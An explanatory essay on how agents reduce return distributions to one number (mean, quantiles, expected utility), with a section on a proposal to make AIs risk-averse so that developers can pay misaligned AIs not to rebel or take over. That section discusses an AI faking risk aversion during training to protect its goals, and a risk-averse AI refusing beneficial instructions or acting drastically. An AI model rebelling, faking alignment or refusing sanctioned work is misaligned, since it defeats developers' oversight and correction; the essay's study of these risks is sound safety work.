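# Which Point of the Return Distribution a Safe Agent Should Act On

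## Return distributions, quantiles and an example

A return distribution is the set of probabilities that an agent assigns to the possible total rewards of an action. Two actions can have the same average return but very different distributions, so an agent needs a rule for reducing each distribution to one number before it can rank them. The most common rule takes the mean. Others take a low quantile, which reflects the return when things go badly, a high quantile, or an average that gives bad outcomes extra weight. Economists and philosophers have argued over such rules, banks use some of them to measure financial risk, and engineers build them into software that learns by trial and error. The choice matters for safety because an action with a good average can carry a small probability of disaster.

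### Agents, policies and returns

In reinforcement learning, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes the state of its environment and chooses an action. After each action it receives a number, the reward, and the environment moves to a new state. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing: for every state, the policy gives the probability of each action. The return is the total reward that the agent collects from a decision onward, usually with a discount on later rewards:

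G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

R₀ is the reward for the current action, R₁ is the reward for the next one, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives two steps later adds 8.1 to the return. Higher returns are better.

Rowland, Munos and colleagues (2024), in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, attribute the randomness of the return to the policy, which may choose actions at random, to the environment's state transitions, and to the rewards. Classical reinforcement learning estimates only the mean of the resulting distribution, while distributional reinforcement learning tries to estimate the whole distribution.

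An agent must choose once among three actions. The sure action returns 10. The risky action returns 16 with probability 0.98 and −200 with probability 0.02. The long shot returns 90 with probability 0.1 and 0 otherwise.

### Mean, median and quantile

The mean weights each return by its probability. For the risky action it is 0.98 × 16 + 0.02 × (−200) = 11.68, a number the agent will never actually receive. The median is the middle of the distribution, or more exactly the quantile at level 50%. In general, the quantile at level τ is the smallest return z for which the probability of getting z or less is at least τ:

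q(τ) = min { z : P(G ≤ z) ≥ τ }

The τ-quantile is the return at which the cumulative probability, added up from the worst return, first reaches τ. The risky action returns −200 with probability 0.02 and 16 with probability 0.98. Its 1% quantile is −200, and its 5% quantile is 16 because the 2% probability at −200 is less than 5%.

The word "smallest" in the definition matters only when the cumulative probability equals τ exactly. For the long shot, the probability of getting 0 or less is exactly 0.9, and so is the probability of getting 50 or less. Rowland and colleagues therefore count every number from 0 to 90 as a 90% quantile of such a distribution, and the formula gives the lowest, 0.

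| Action | Mean | Median | 1% quantile | 5% quantile | 95% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Risky action | 11.68 | 16 | −200 | 16 | 16 |
| Long shot | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 90 |
| Highest | Risky | Risky | Sure | Risky | Long shot |

An agent that maximizes the mean, the median or the 5% quantile takes the risky action. One that maximizes the 1% quantile takes the sure action, and one that maximizes the 95% quantile takes the long shot. The sure action has the highest quantile at levels up to and including 2%, the risky action at levels above 2% and up to and including 90%, and the long shot at levels above 90%. A designer who raises the level from 1% to 5% therefore switches the agent from the sure action to the risky one, even though the odds and stakes stay the same.

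### How an agent learns quantiles

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to estimate its return distributions from the returns it sees. *Distributional Reinforcement Learning with Quantile Regression* (Dabney, Rowland and colleagues, 2017) introduced what is now a standard way to do this. An earlier agent, C51, used a fixed grid of possible returns and learned the probability of each. The quantile regression agent instead keeps m estimates for every action, each with a fixed probability of 1/m, and learns the return for each estimate. The i-th estimate targets the quantile at level (2i − 1)/2m, so ten estimates target the 5%, 15%, 25% and so on up to 95% quantiles.

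What sends each estimate to its own level is an unequal penalty for errors. An agent that wants the mean can minimise the squared error, which treats an estimate 5 too high exactly like an estimate 5 too low. Quantile regression instead multiplies the size of the error by τ when the estimate is too low and by 1 − τ when it is too high. At τ = 0.05 an overestimate costs nineteen times as much as an underestimate of the same size, so the best estimate lies near the bottom of the distribution. Rowland and colleagues derive from this penalty a simple rule for adjusting an estimate θ after each return G:

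θ ← θ + α(τ − 1[G < θ])

Here α is a small step size, and the bracketed term is 1 if the return fell below the estimate and 0 otherwise. A return at or above the estimate moves it up by ατ, and a return below moves it down by α(1 − τ), regardless of the distance between them. Rojas and Lee (2025) explain in *A Differential Perspective on Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the estimate θ settles at the quantile at level τ because its average movement is zero when the probability of a return below θ equals τ.

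Suppose we apply the rule to the risky action's returns, with one estimate for τ = 0.05 and another for τ = 0.01, both starting between −200 and 16. Returns fall below these estimates 2% of the time, so each return moves an estimate by α(τ − 0.02) on average. The 5% estimate rises by 0.03α per return on average until it reaches 16, and if it overshoots, every return pushes it back down. The 1% estimate falls by 0.01α per return on average until it reaches −200.

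In practice an agent seldom waits for a full return. It adds the reward it has just received to each discounted quantile estimate for the next state, and treats the results as sample returns. This makes each estimate depend on other estimates, and for several years nobody had shown that the process converges. Rowland and colleagues proved that it does so with probability 1, and bounded how far the resulting estimates can be from the true distribution.

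Whether the estimates reflect a rare disaster can depend on how many there are. The following figures assume that every estimate for the risky action has reached its proper level. With ten estimates, the lowest is for the 5% quantile, so all ten equal 16, and their average is 16 instead of 11.68. With 32, the number that Dabney and colleagues used in a small test on a grid, one estimate is −200 and the average is 9.25, which would make the sure action look better. With 200, the number they used for Atari video games, four estimates are −200 and the average is exactly 11.68.

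As the number of quantile estimates grows, the outermost levels move closer to 0 and 1, where returns can be so sparse that a small sampling error shifts a quantile a long way. In *Near Minimax Rates for Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng and Zhang (2026) found that these errors largely average out when accuracy is measured across all the quantiles, but can grow with the number of estimates when the measure emphasises the largest errors. The lowest quantiles, which matter most to a cautious designer, can therefore be among the hardest to estimate accurately.

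### What agents do with the quantiles

Most agents average the quantiles they have learned. The average of equally weighted quantiles estimates the mean, so, as Rojas and Lee point out, an agent that picks the action with the highest average maximises expected return, as a classical agent does. The 2017 agent did this. A year later, Dabney, Ostrovski and colleagues (2018) observed in *Implicit Quantile Networks for Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the recent distributional agents had all based their policies entirely on the mean. According to *SciPhy Reinforcement Learning for Portfolio Optimization* (2026), most distributional methods still do, and so give up part of the benefit of knowing the distribution.

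There are practical and theoretical reasons to learn a whole distribution and then act only on its mean. Learning the distribution can improve performance. Across 57 Atari games, the best version of the 2017 agent reached a median score of 211% of the human baseline, against 178% for C51 and 79% for DQN, the agent it extended, which learns only the mean. Such gains might arise because a distribution gives a neural network more to learn from than a single number does, a hypothesis that Rowland and colleagues mention. Many of the theoretical guarantees for distributional methods that choose their own actions hold only if the agent acts on the mean.

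The learned quantiles need not be weighted equally, however. In *Preference-Augmented Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Navigation*, Zhang, Chang and colleagues (2026) write an action's value as a weighted average of its quantiles, so a designer can express an attitude to risk by choosing the weights. Equal weights give the mean, and putting all the weight on one quantile gives the rules in the last three columns of the table. According to the paper, robot navigation systems commonly rank a trained agent's actions at deployment by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the mean of the worst outcomes that make up a chosen fraction of the distribution.

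*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* describes AlphaTensor, a system that searches for faster ways to multiply matrices and uses a risk-seeking value instead of the usual mean. Its environment was deterministic, and its developers cared mainly about the best sequence of moves it could find. Unlike a robot moving among obstacles, AlphaTensor loses only some computing time when a search fails, while a successful search yields an algorithm that anyone can reuse, so it made sense to favour long shots.

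### Chance and ignorance

An agent can have two different reasons for giving the risky action a 2% probability of returning −200. It may know that the action fails at random one time in fifty. This is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the environment and remains however much the agent learns. Or it may be 98% confident in a model on which the action always returns 16, and 2% confident in a rival model on which it always returns −200. This is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, about which model of the environment is true, and data can reduce it. The return distribution is the same in both cases, but a single trial would remove the uncertainty only in the second. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates the difference with a coin and a word. Someone who knows no Swahili may be as unsure whether "kichwa"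 means head or tail as whether a coin will land heads or tails, but can resolve only the first uncertainty by looking up the answer.

The boundary is less firm than the coin suggests. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) explains that it often depends on the model, since a model that tracks more variables may account for what a simpler one treats as noise. Also, not all data reduces ignorance. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) constructs a case in which all the data come from one situation and the unknown fact affects only another. No amount of further data from the first situation reduces the uncertainty, but one observation from the second removes it. An agent that repeats a familiar action may therefore never learn what an untried one would do.

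Dabney and colleagues stress that the distribution learned by the method above is meant to capture the randomness of returns in the environment, not the agent's uncertainty about its own estimates. This omission matters most when the agent has little data. An agent that has tried the risky action twenty times has about a two-in-three probability of never having met the loss. In that case, every return it has seen pulls all its quantile estimates, including the lowest, towards 16. Acting on a low learned quantile gives no protection against a danger that is missing from the data. An agent may also need to treat the two kinds of uncertainty differently, because it can sometimes act to reduce its uncertainty about its estimates.

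### The designer's choice

Engineers already face choices like the one between the sure and the risky action. In *Risk-Sensitive Mission Planning for Multi-Target On-Orbit Inspection via Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, Abdin (2026) trained agents to decide which of five satellites a spacecraft should inspect next. Inspecting a target in a high-risk state, such as tumbling, earned a premium if it succeeded and incurred a loss if it failed, and Abdin set the premium so that the gamble had the higher expected value. Compared with agents that acted on the mean, agents that penalised variance had roughly half the variance in mission return, a lower probability of a mission loss, and a lower mean return.

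Learning the return distribution does not tell a designer which of these agents to build. The designer still needs what *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) calls "a principled way to convert that distribution into a scalar objective". In the example, an agent that maximizes the mean or the 5% quantile accepts a 2% chance of losing 200 for 6 extra points. An agent that maximizes the 1% quantile refuses, and would refuse even if the gain were 10,000. Which point of the distribution should a safe agent act on, and is a single point enough?

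## The case for acting on the mean

On the standard theory of rational choice, an agent should act on the mean of its utility, which need not be the mean of its return. Utility is a number that measures how much the agent prefers an outcome to the alternatives. The expected utility of an action A is the average of the utilities U(o) of its possible outcomes o, each weighted by its probability given A:

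EU(A) = Σ P(o | A) × U(o)

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Rivals to Expected Utility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022) describes expected utility theory as the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality. It lists risk aversion and unbounded value among the four major challenges to the theory.

### Four axioms and a theorem

In 1947 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences over lotteries satisfy four axioms ranks those lotteries by expected utility. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each.

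- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if it likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if it prefers A to B and B to C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
- Independence: if it prefers A to B, it also prefers a chance of A, with C otherwise, to the same chance of B, with C otherwise.

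For any such agent, there is a utility function u on outcomes such that the agent prefers one lottery to another exactly when the first has the higher mean of u. This function is unique apart from its zero point and unit. Conversely, an agent that maximises the mean of some u meets all four axioms. The agent need not calculate anything or know that it has a utility function.

The proof constructs u by assigning the worst outcome a utility of 0 and the best a utility of 1. By continuity, for every outcome in between there is a probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and taking a gamble that yields the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. By independence, we can replace every outcome in a lottery with its equivalent gamble. Each lottery is then equivalent to a single chance of getting the best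 outcome, and the agent prefers the lottery with the highest chance.

In the running example, the worst return is −200 and the best is 90. An agent that cares only about the mean return would swap a sure 10 for a 72.4% chance of 90 and a 27.6% chance of −200, since that gamble also averages 10. A more cautious agent might insist on a 98.8% chance of 90 before swapping. The utility of 10 is therefore 0.724 for the first agent and 0.988 for the second.

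The independence axiom rules out acting on a quantile. An agent that maximises the 1% quantile prefers the sure action to the risky one. Suppose that a random draw will give it 12 with probability 0.6, and will otherwise leave it with whichever action it has picked. The 1% quantile of the whole arrangement is 10 if it picks the sure action, but 12 if it picks the risky one, because the probability of losing 200 is then only 0.8%. The agent therefore now prefers the risky action. Yet if the draw does not give it 12, it faces the original choice and prefers the sure action again. Others may be able to exploit this inconsistency.

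The essay *Why you must maximize expected utility* argues that an agent must satisfy the axioms to steer the future in a consistent direction. Critics mostly object to the independence axiom. They point to the Allais choices, in which many people's preferences violate it, and some, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak, have built rival theories without it.

### Where the caution goes

The axioms don't require an agent to be risk-neutral about money or reward. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that each extra coin is worth less to someone who already has many. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice: Expected Utility* gives his example of a lottery ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing. A rich man would be sensible to buy the ticket for 9,000 ducats, but a pauper would not. The odds and prizes are the same for both, so the difference must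 lie in what the prizes are worth to them.

Defenders of expected utility put caution into the utility function rather than the probabilities. Suppose an agent could gain 10 but has a 2% chance of losing 200. If losing 200 is far more than twenty times as bad as gaining 10 is good, the utilities should reflect that. The 2% is how likely the agent thinks the loss is, so an agent that gave the loss a weight of 10% would be acting as if it were five times more likely than the agent believes. Rules that give extra weight to the worst outcomes also conflict with the independence axiom, because they make the weight of one outcome depend on how it compares with the others.

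Suppose that the returns in the running example are amounts of some good, and that the agent's utility for an amount x is

u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/50)

The first 50 units add 0.63 to utility and the next 50 add 0.23. Utility never exceeds 1. Losses count for much more, with a loss of 200 giving a utility of −53.6. The expected utility of the risky action is therefore 0.98 × 0.274 + 0.02 × (−53.6), or about −0.80.

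| Action | Mean return | Expected utility | Equally good sure return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure action | 10 | 0.18 | 10 |
| Risky action | 11.68 | −0.80 | −29.5 |
| Long shot | 9 | 0.08 | 4.4 |

An agent that maximises the mean of this utility chooses the sure action, and would rather lose 29 for certain than take the risky one. It would accept the risky action only if the probability of the loss were below about 1 in 580, and this threshold would be lower for a larger loss. An agent that acts on the 1% quantile accepts the risky action whenever the probability is below 1 in 100, no matter how large the loss is.

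The theorem does not determine the number 50, and with 1,000 instead, the same formula favours the risky action. A designer who adopts expected utility still has to decide how cautious the agent should be and what its rewards represent. If the designer chose −200 to express how bad the disaster is, all things considered, the returns are already utilities. The mean of 11.68 is then the right figure, and applying a risk-averse utility function to the returns would count the same caution twice.

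### The long run and losses that end it

A separate argument for the mean is based on repetition. If an agent takes the risky action many times, and each result is independent of the others, its average return will settle near 11.68, above the 10 from the sure action. The agent needs many repetitions before it can rely on this advantage. Over 10 choices, it has an 18% probability of ending up with less than the sure action would have given, because a single loss is enough to put it behind. That probability rises to 32% over 100 choices, then drops to about 5% over 1,000 and to less than one in a million over 10,000.

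In a comment on *On expected utility, part 1*, a reader concludes from this that any agent that prefers more wealth to less should choose the highest mean every time if it expects enough repetitions, whatever the exact shape of its utility function. That is true of many utility functions but not of the one above. For exponential functions like that one, the equally good sure returns of independent gambles add up. The agent treats one risky action as a sure loss of 29.5, so it treats 10,000 of them as a sure loss of about 295,000. It turns down a package that would almost certainly leave it better off, because the few sequences with an extraordinary number of losses outweigh all the others in its expected utility.

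The long-run argument also assumes that the agent can keep choosing. Suppose the loss of 200 destroys the agent. If it always takes the risky action, it succeeds 49 times on average before it fails, so its expected total is at most 49 × 16 − 200 = 584, however many choices it is offered. The sure action yields more than that in 59 choices. *Decisions under risk*, a set of study notes, lists a related objection, gambler's ruin, in which a gambler with finite wealth who keeps playing a fair game eventually goes broke with probability 1.

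An agent can still use the mean in such a case if it takes the mean of the total return over the whole sequence. A fatal loss then counts as a loss of 200 plus everything the agent would have earned later. With 1,000 choices ahead and no discounting, an agent that maximised its expected total would take the sure action until only eight choices were left, then switch to the risky one because it had little future return left to lose. It would be a mistake to judge each choice by its own mean on the assumption that luck evens out, because a single fatal loss can end the sequence.

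### A proposal to make AIs risk-averse

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report by the philosophers Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill, applies this approach to AI safety. It recommends training AIs to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing marginal utility. Such an AI would rather have a guaranteed $40 than a coin flip for $100 or nothing, although the gamble is worth $50 on average. The report's main example uses the same kind of function as above, u(w) = 1 − exp(−0.01w), where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Under this function, the sure $40 has a utility of 0.330 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.316. Economists call this constant absolute risk aversion (CARA), because the agent accepts the same gambles whether it has $1 or $1 million.

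The proposal is a second line of defence in case an AI turns out misaligned, with goals its developers did not intend. Suppose an AI wants to make as many paperclips as possible but expects its developers to modify it or shut it down if it starts doing so openly. It then has little to lose by rebelling. The developers could give it something to lose by paying it to cooperate and letting it spend the money more or less as it likes. If the AI is risk-neutral and thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe, they would have to offer it more than half the universe.

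For the risk-averse AI, even the whole universe has a utility of at most 1, so a 50% chance of it is worth at most 0.5. Suppose the AI thinks there is only a 51% chance that its developers will keep their promise to pay. An offer of x dollars is then worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which exceeds 0.5 once x reaches about $394. If the AI discounts future payments at 10% a year, that is equivalent to a wage of about 10 cents a day.

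The deal works only if the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought concedes that this will not hold for an AI powerful enough to be nearly certain of winning. It hopes developers could first pay less powerful AIs to reveal their misalignment and help align the more powerful ones.

The degree of risk aversion does not have to be exact. With a coefficient of 0.000001 instead of 0.01, the AI is nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000, and about $3.94 million would still buy its cooperation in the same situation. Too much risk aversion is also dangerous, because an extremely risk-averse AI would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394.

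Forethought argues that timid AIs could still take risks on other people's behalf, because the aversion applies only to the AI's own resources. Hedge fund traders are mostly cautious with their own money, but their employers design bonuses that lead them to be nearly risk-neutral with the fund's. One objection is that a sophisticated AI would reason its way out of preferring a 51% chance of $394 to a 50% chance of the universe. Forethought grants that the preference looks unwise, but points out that a CARA agent meets all four axioms, which protects it against the usual schemes for exploiting inconsistent agents. Repetition gives it no reason to change either, since it rejects a bundle of independent gambles whenever it rejects each one. This helps keep the AI timid, although the same property looked like a fault in the case of the 10,000 risky actions.

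Forethought suggests several methods for making an AI risk-averse. Developers could describe the AI as risk-averse in the document that sets out its intended character, or train it on synthetic texts about risk-averse AIs. They could also reward risk-averse answers to hypothetical questions, or adjust the AI's internal activity with a "steering vector" while it runs. Two more ambitious methods use real payments. In Resource Lottery Training, the AI chooses between lotteries such as $4 for sure and a 50% chance of $10. Developers reinforce the choice that the target utility function favours, then run the lottery and let the AI decide how to use its winnings. Payment-Augmented Reinforcement Learning pays the AI during ordinary training, under a formula that makes its expected utility rise whenever its expected return does. An AI that learns to maximise its mean return therefore also learns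 to make risk-averse choices about money.

### Whether the caution carries over

Developers can offer an AI gambles over a few hundred dollars, but they cannot safely offer it a real chance to take over the world. *Can risk aversion learned at low stakes generalize*, a post about experiments on this problem, explains that developers have to train in controlled environments and hope the behaviour persists outside them. Risk aversion that holds for $1,000 but fails when the prize is the universe would be useless as a safeguard.

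Forethought replies that every alignment method faces this problem, and that developers can partly test for it, for example by training on prizes below $1,000 and testing on prizes of up to $100,000. The target function is simple, which may help it extend to new cases. An AI also does not need to follow it exactly, as long as it prefers the payments people actually offer to the takeover opportunities that arise.

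An AI with long-term goals might also fake risk aversion during training to protect those goals. Forethought replies that risk aversion seems quick to learn, so training might instil it before the AI is capable of such a plan. It cites an experiment in which 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This is suggestive at best, since as far as anyone knows GPT-4o had no plan of its own to protect, and Forethought calls its claims about the speed of learning speculative.

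Early experiments show partial success. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues' *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-8B on low-stakes gambles and tested it on gambles up to 98 orders of magnitude larger. Before training, the model chose the safe, cooperative option 2% of the time. Training on worked examples raised this to around 70%, training on pairs of better and worse answers to 52%, and a steering vector to 39%. The paper concludes that the effect is not yet consistent enough for a reliable failsafe. Even the best of these methods falls far short, because the model still fails to choose the safe option about three times in ten and a single successful rebellion could be irreversible.

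In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) instead wrote descriptions of a risk-averse character and trained four models to behave as if those descriptions were always in their context. In tests with a different decision format, the best versions of the two Qwen models chose the target action 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46–57% for models trained directly on the original format. With the two Gemma models, direct training did as well or better, and the larger one became too cautious on every question designed to test the exact degree of risk aversion. All four models also became more inclined toward immediate rewards, an unintended side effect.

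Some leading models already become more cautious as the stakes rise. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) measured the share of a gamble's expected value that models would give up for certainty. For Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, that share rose from about 5% at the lowest stakes to roughly 15% at $10 million. This trend is encouraging, but the proposal needs far more caution than these models show. An agent with Forethought's example function would value an even chance of $20 million or nothing at about $69.

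### Tiny probabilities of vast stakes

The main worry about the mean is that an unlikely outcome can dominate it if the stakes are large enough. In the St Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2 if that takes one toss, 4 if two, 8 if three, and so on. The probability that the game lasts n tosses is 1/2ⁿ and the prize is 2ⁿ, so each length adds 1 to the mean, which is therefore infinite. An agent that maximised its mean return would give up any finite sum to play, despite a 75% chance of winning 4 or less. People typically offer only a small amount, according to *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which used the game to test 28 language models.

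The infinite mean depends on prizes that nobody could pay. If the bank can pay no more than about a million (2²⁰), the mean is 21. But a rule for rational choice should also work when an agent cannot rule out enormous stakes. In a thought experiment called Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for 5 units of a good and promises to return tomorrow with a vast reward. The agent thinks there is a one-in-a-trillion chance that the stranger will keep the promise. If the stranger promises ten trillion units, the expected gain is 10, so an agent that maximises the mean hands over the 5. If the agent is more sceptical, the stranger can promise a larger reward.

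One reply is that the agent should grow more sceptical as the promised reward grows. If the probability of receiving N is always less than 5/N, no promise is worth 5. This has some basis when the claim concerns people. In a world where one individual decides the fate of N others, only about one person in N can be that individual, so anyone who seems to be in that position should suspect a mistake. The argument is weaker for money or pleasure, where N doesn't count people. A general preference for simple hypotheses doesn't solve the problem either, because a short description can specify an enormous number, and the penalty for the description's complexity is too small to offset it.

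The probability must also fall faster than the stakes rise. In the St Petersburg game it falls exactly as fast, so the mean is infinite. But an agent whose probabilities fall faster than the stakes rise will be very hard to convince when the stakes really are enormous. If it starts with a probability of one in 10⁵⁰ that some action would cause a cosmic-scale disaster, hardly any warning would be strong enough to change its mind.

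The other reply is to put a ceiling on utility. The agent with u(x) = 1 − exp(−x/50) would pay only about 6 to play the St Petersburg game, and would give the stranger 5 only if it thought the chance of the reward was at least 9.5%. A concave function without a ceiling is not enough. Logarithmic utility gives the original game a finite value, but if the prizes grow so fast that their utilities double with each toss, the expected utility is infinite again. Forethought's proposal also relies on a ceiling, because without one some possible payoff would always be large enough to make the AI rebel, however small its chance of success.

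This particular function is bounded above but not below, which leaves the agent exposed to threats. For the agent in the running example, a one-in-a-billion chance of losing 1,040 outweighs a near-certain gain of any size. An agent that maximised its mean return would treat that risk as a loss of about a millionth of a unit. Forethought describes a similar AI that likes blue paperclips and hates red ones, and gives up a near-certainty of arbitrarily many blue ones to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. Forethought acknowledges that an AI with such preferences about human welfare might refuse a beneficial instruction because of a tiny risk of a terrible future, or do something far more drastic to prevent such a future.

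Forethought's partial answer is that such an AI could use its pay to soften a catastrophe, which it values almost as much as preventing one. If the AI is 90% sure that it could receive and spend its pay if a catastrophe happened, it will tolerate instructions that make catastrophe up to about ten times as likely. It would have to be 99.9% sure to tolerate an instruction that raised a very low risk a thousandfold. Forethought therefore advises companies not to combine this kind of risk aversion with the goal of maximising welfare without constraints.

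A designer could add a floor as well as a ceiling and still satisfy the four axioms. This would limit the force of threats, but the agent would see almost no difference between a disaster near the floor and one ten times worse. It would therefore choose a risk of the larger disaster over a slightly higher risk of the smaller one.

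## Acting on a single quantile

A designer who puts a floor or a ceiling on utility has to decide how much worse one disaster is than another, but an agent that acts on a quantile needs only a ranking of the outcomes from worst to best. Charles Manski proposed this rule in *Ordinal Utility Models of Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, a 1986 working paper published in 1988. Marzena Rostek derived it from axioms in *Quantile Maximization in Decision Theory* (2010), much as von Neumann and Morgenstern had done for expected utility.

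### From the worst case to the best

A quantile maximiser has a fixed level τ and picks the action whose return distribution has the highest τ-quantile. At τ = 0, the quantile is defined separately as the lowest outcome with nonzero probability. The agent then follows maximin, which picks the action with the highest worst case. In the running example, that is the sure action. At τ = 1, the agent follows maximax, which picks the action with the highest best case, so it takes the long shot.

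Critics have long objected that both rules base the choice on outcomes that may be extremely unlikely. Rostek remarks that a maximin agent would never invest or drive a car. Such an agent also makes almost no use of its beliefs, since it considers only whether an outcome is possible, not how probable it is. Probabilities do matter at quantile levels strictly between 0 and 1.

Under Rostek's central axiom, every action has a pivotal event. The agent doesn't care how outcomes outside that event change, as long as the better ones stay at least as good as the pivotal outcome and the worse ones stay no better than it. For an agent with τ = 0.05 considering the risky action, the pivotal event is success, which returns 16. The loss of 200 could become a loss of 2 or of 2,000,000 without changing how the agent values the action. For an agent with τ = 0.01, the pivotal event is the loss, and the 16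 could become 16 million with no effect.

The agent therefore always values a gamble exactly as much as one of its possible outcomes. The agent with τ = 0.05 values the risky action at 16, as if the loss could not happen. Rostek proved that any agent whose preferences satisfy this axiom and four others, on matters such as consistent ordering and continuity, behaves as a quantile maximiser with a fixed τ.

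### Why only the ranking matters

Suppose that m is any strictly increasing function, so that it may stretch or squeeze the scale of utility but never reorders outcomes. Manski showed that the quantile simply moves with the scale:

q(τ) of m(u) = m(q(τ) of u)

The action with the highest quantile therefore still has the highest quantile after the change. The exponential utility function that made the mean maximiser avoid the risky action does not change any quantile maximiser's choice. A designer can make such an agent more cautious only by changing τ, not by penalising disasters more heavily.

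Lowering τ makes a quantile maximiser more cautious, in a sense that Manski and Rostek both make precise. One action carries more downside risk than another, relative to some outcome x, if it is at least as likely to fall below any given level up to x and at least as likely to exceed any given level from x upwards. The risky action carries more downside risk than the sure one, relative to 10. If a quantile maximiser likes the less risky action at least as much as the riskier one, so does every quantile maximiser with a lower τ. This measure of caution doesn't depend on the size of the gamble or the agent's wealth.

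The definition does not cover some pairs of actions. The long shot never loses anything, but it is much more likely than the risky action to return less than 16. An agent with τ = 0.01 prefers the long shot, one with τ = 0.5 prefers the risky action, and one with τ = 0.95 prefers the long shot again.

Essentially no other rule works from the ranking alone. Chambers (2009), in *An axiomatization of quantiles on the domain of distribution functions*, showed that quantiles are the only rules that move with the scale as above, satisfy a technical continuity condition, and respect stochastic dominance. One action dominates another if, for every level of return, it is at least as likely to reach that level. Fadina, Liu and Wang (2022), in *One axiom to rule them all*, strengthened the first condition slightly, by letting m be flat in places, and found that the other two then follow from it.

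Quantile maximisers respect dominance only weakly, however. If the risky action's loss shrinks from 200 to 100, the new action dominates the old one, but an agent with τ = 0.05 is indifferent between them. Manski thought this a flaw and suggested breaking ties with further criteria. For instance, an agent could compare the 1% quantiles whenever the 5% quantiles are equal, and would then prefer the smaller loss. But if the action with the larger loss returned 16.01 on success instead of 16, the agent would choose that action, because the 5% quantiles would no longer be equal.

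### What the rule has going for it

Extreme outcomes with tiny probabilities can dominate a mean but barely affect a quantile. Quantiles also exist for distributions with no finite mean, such as the St Petersburg game, where the median prize is 2 and the 95% quantile is 32. In Pascal's mugging, a stranger asks for money and promises a huge reward in return. If the chance of the stranger keeping the promise is one in a trillion, an agent that maximises the τ-quantile refuses, however large the reward, unless τ is within a trillionth of 1.

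The rule also suits outcomes that people can rank but not measure, such as careers or school grades. Expected utility requires an analyst to assign numbers to these outcomes, and the recommendation may depend on which numbers the analyst picks.

Rostek adds a case in which using a quantile guards against manipulation. A planner asks citizens how dense a road network they want, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the planner builds to the mean answer, people exaggerate to pull it towards their own preference, and they exaggerate more as the number of citizens grows. Nobody gains by lying if the planner builds to the median instead. In Rostek's simulations, the median gave higher expected welfare at every population size, even though the planner aimed to maximise total welfare.

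Manski did not present his rule as superior to expected utility. He regarded each as one narrowly specified model of rational behaviour among several.

### Disasters below the threshold

The same property causes a safety problem. If the loss in the running example grows from 200 to 2,000,000, the mean return of the risky action falls to about −39,984, but an agent with τ = 0.05 still takes it.

Lowering τ to 1% makes this agent refuse, but it only moves the threshold. Even when the probability of a loss exceeds τ, the size of the loss matters only when the agent compares it with other outcomes that bad. Chambers's theorem leaves no ordinal alternative, so a designer who wants the agent to treat a loss of 2,000,000 as worse than a loss of 200 by a definite amount must use more than the ranking of outcomes.

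The threshold also distorts how much return the agent will give up for safety. Suppose an action returns 16 if it succeeds and −200 if it fails. An agent with τ = 0.05 would give up almost 216 to cut the probability of failure from 5.1% to 4.9%, because that raises its 5% quantile from −200 to 16. It would give up nothing to cut the probability from 4.9% to zero, or from 90% to 6%. We should expect an agent that searches through many plans to choose ones that use up the permitted 5% whenever the extra risk brings any gain.

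*An axiomatization of Λ-quantiles* (2021) studies a more flexible rule, in which the level varies with the outcome. A designer could set it at 1% for returns below −100 and at 5% for all others. The value of an action is then the lowest return at which the cumulative probability reaches the level set for that return. The agent accepts a 2% chance of losing 50, which is under the 5% limit, but refuses a 2% chance of losing 200, which exceeds the 1% limit. This is closer to what a safety engineer would want, but the agent still ignores any disaster with a probability below 1%. The rule also loses a property of ordinary quantiles called locality, so making a bad outcome worse can now change the action's value, which is an improvement for safety.

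Rostek herself warns against maximising quantiles when the spread of outcomes matters. A quantile maximiser has no general preference for diversification, and critics make the same complaint about value at risk, the quantile of losses that banks use. In Rostek's model of health insurance, a risk-averse agent that maximises expected utility insures itself fully when insurance is available at a fair price. Among quantile maximisers, only those with τ = 0 do so, and some buy no insurance at all.

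### Armstrong's case for the median

In the 2015 post *Median utility rather than mean?*, the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong defended maximizing median utility. He knew that this violates the independence and continuity axioms, so he proposed that the agent choose a policy for its whole life at the outset, picking the one with the highest median total utility. An agent that chooses only once faces no sequence of decisions in which others could exploit its inconsistency.

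Armstrong also argued that such an agent would usually behave much like one that maximises the mean. The gap between the median and the mean is never larger than the average distance of outcomes from the mean, and this distance tends to shrink relative to the total as the agent faces more choices. The table shows this effect in the running example, with totals for an agent that takes the same action every time and gets independent results.

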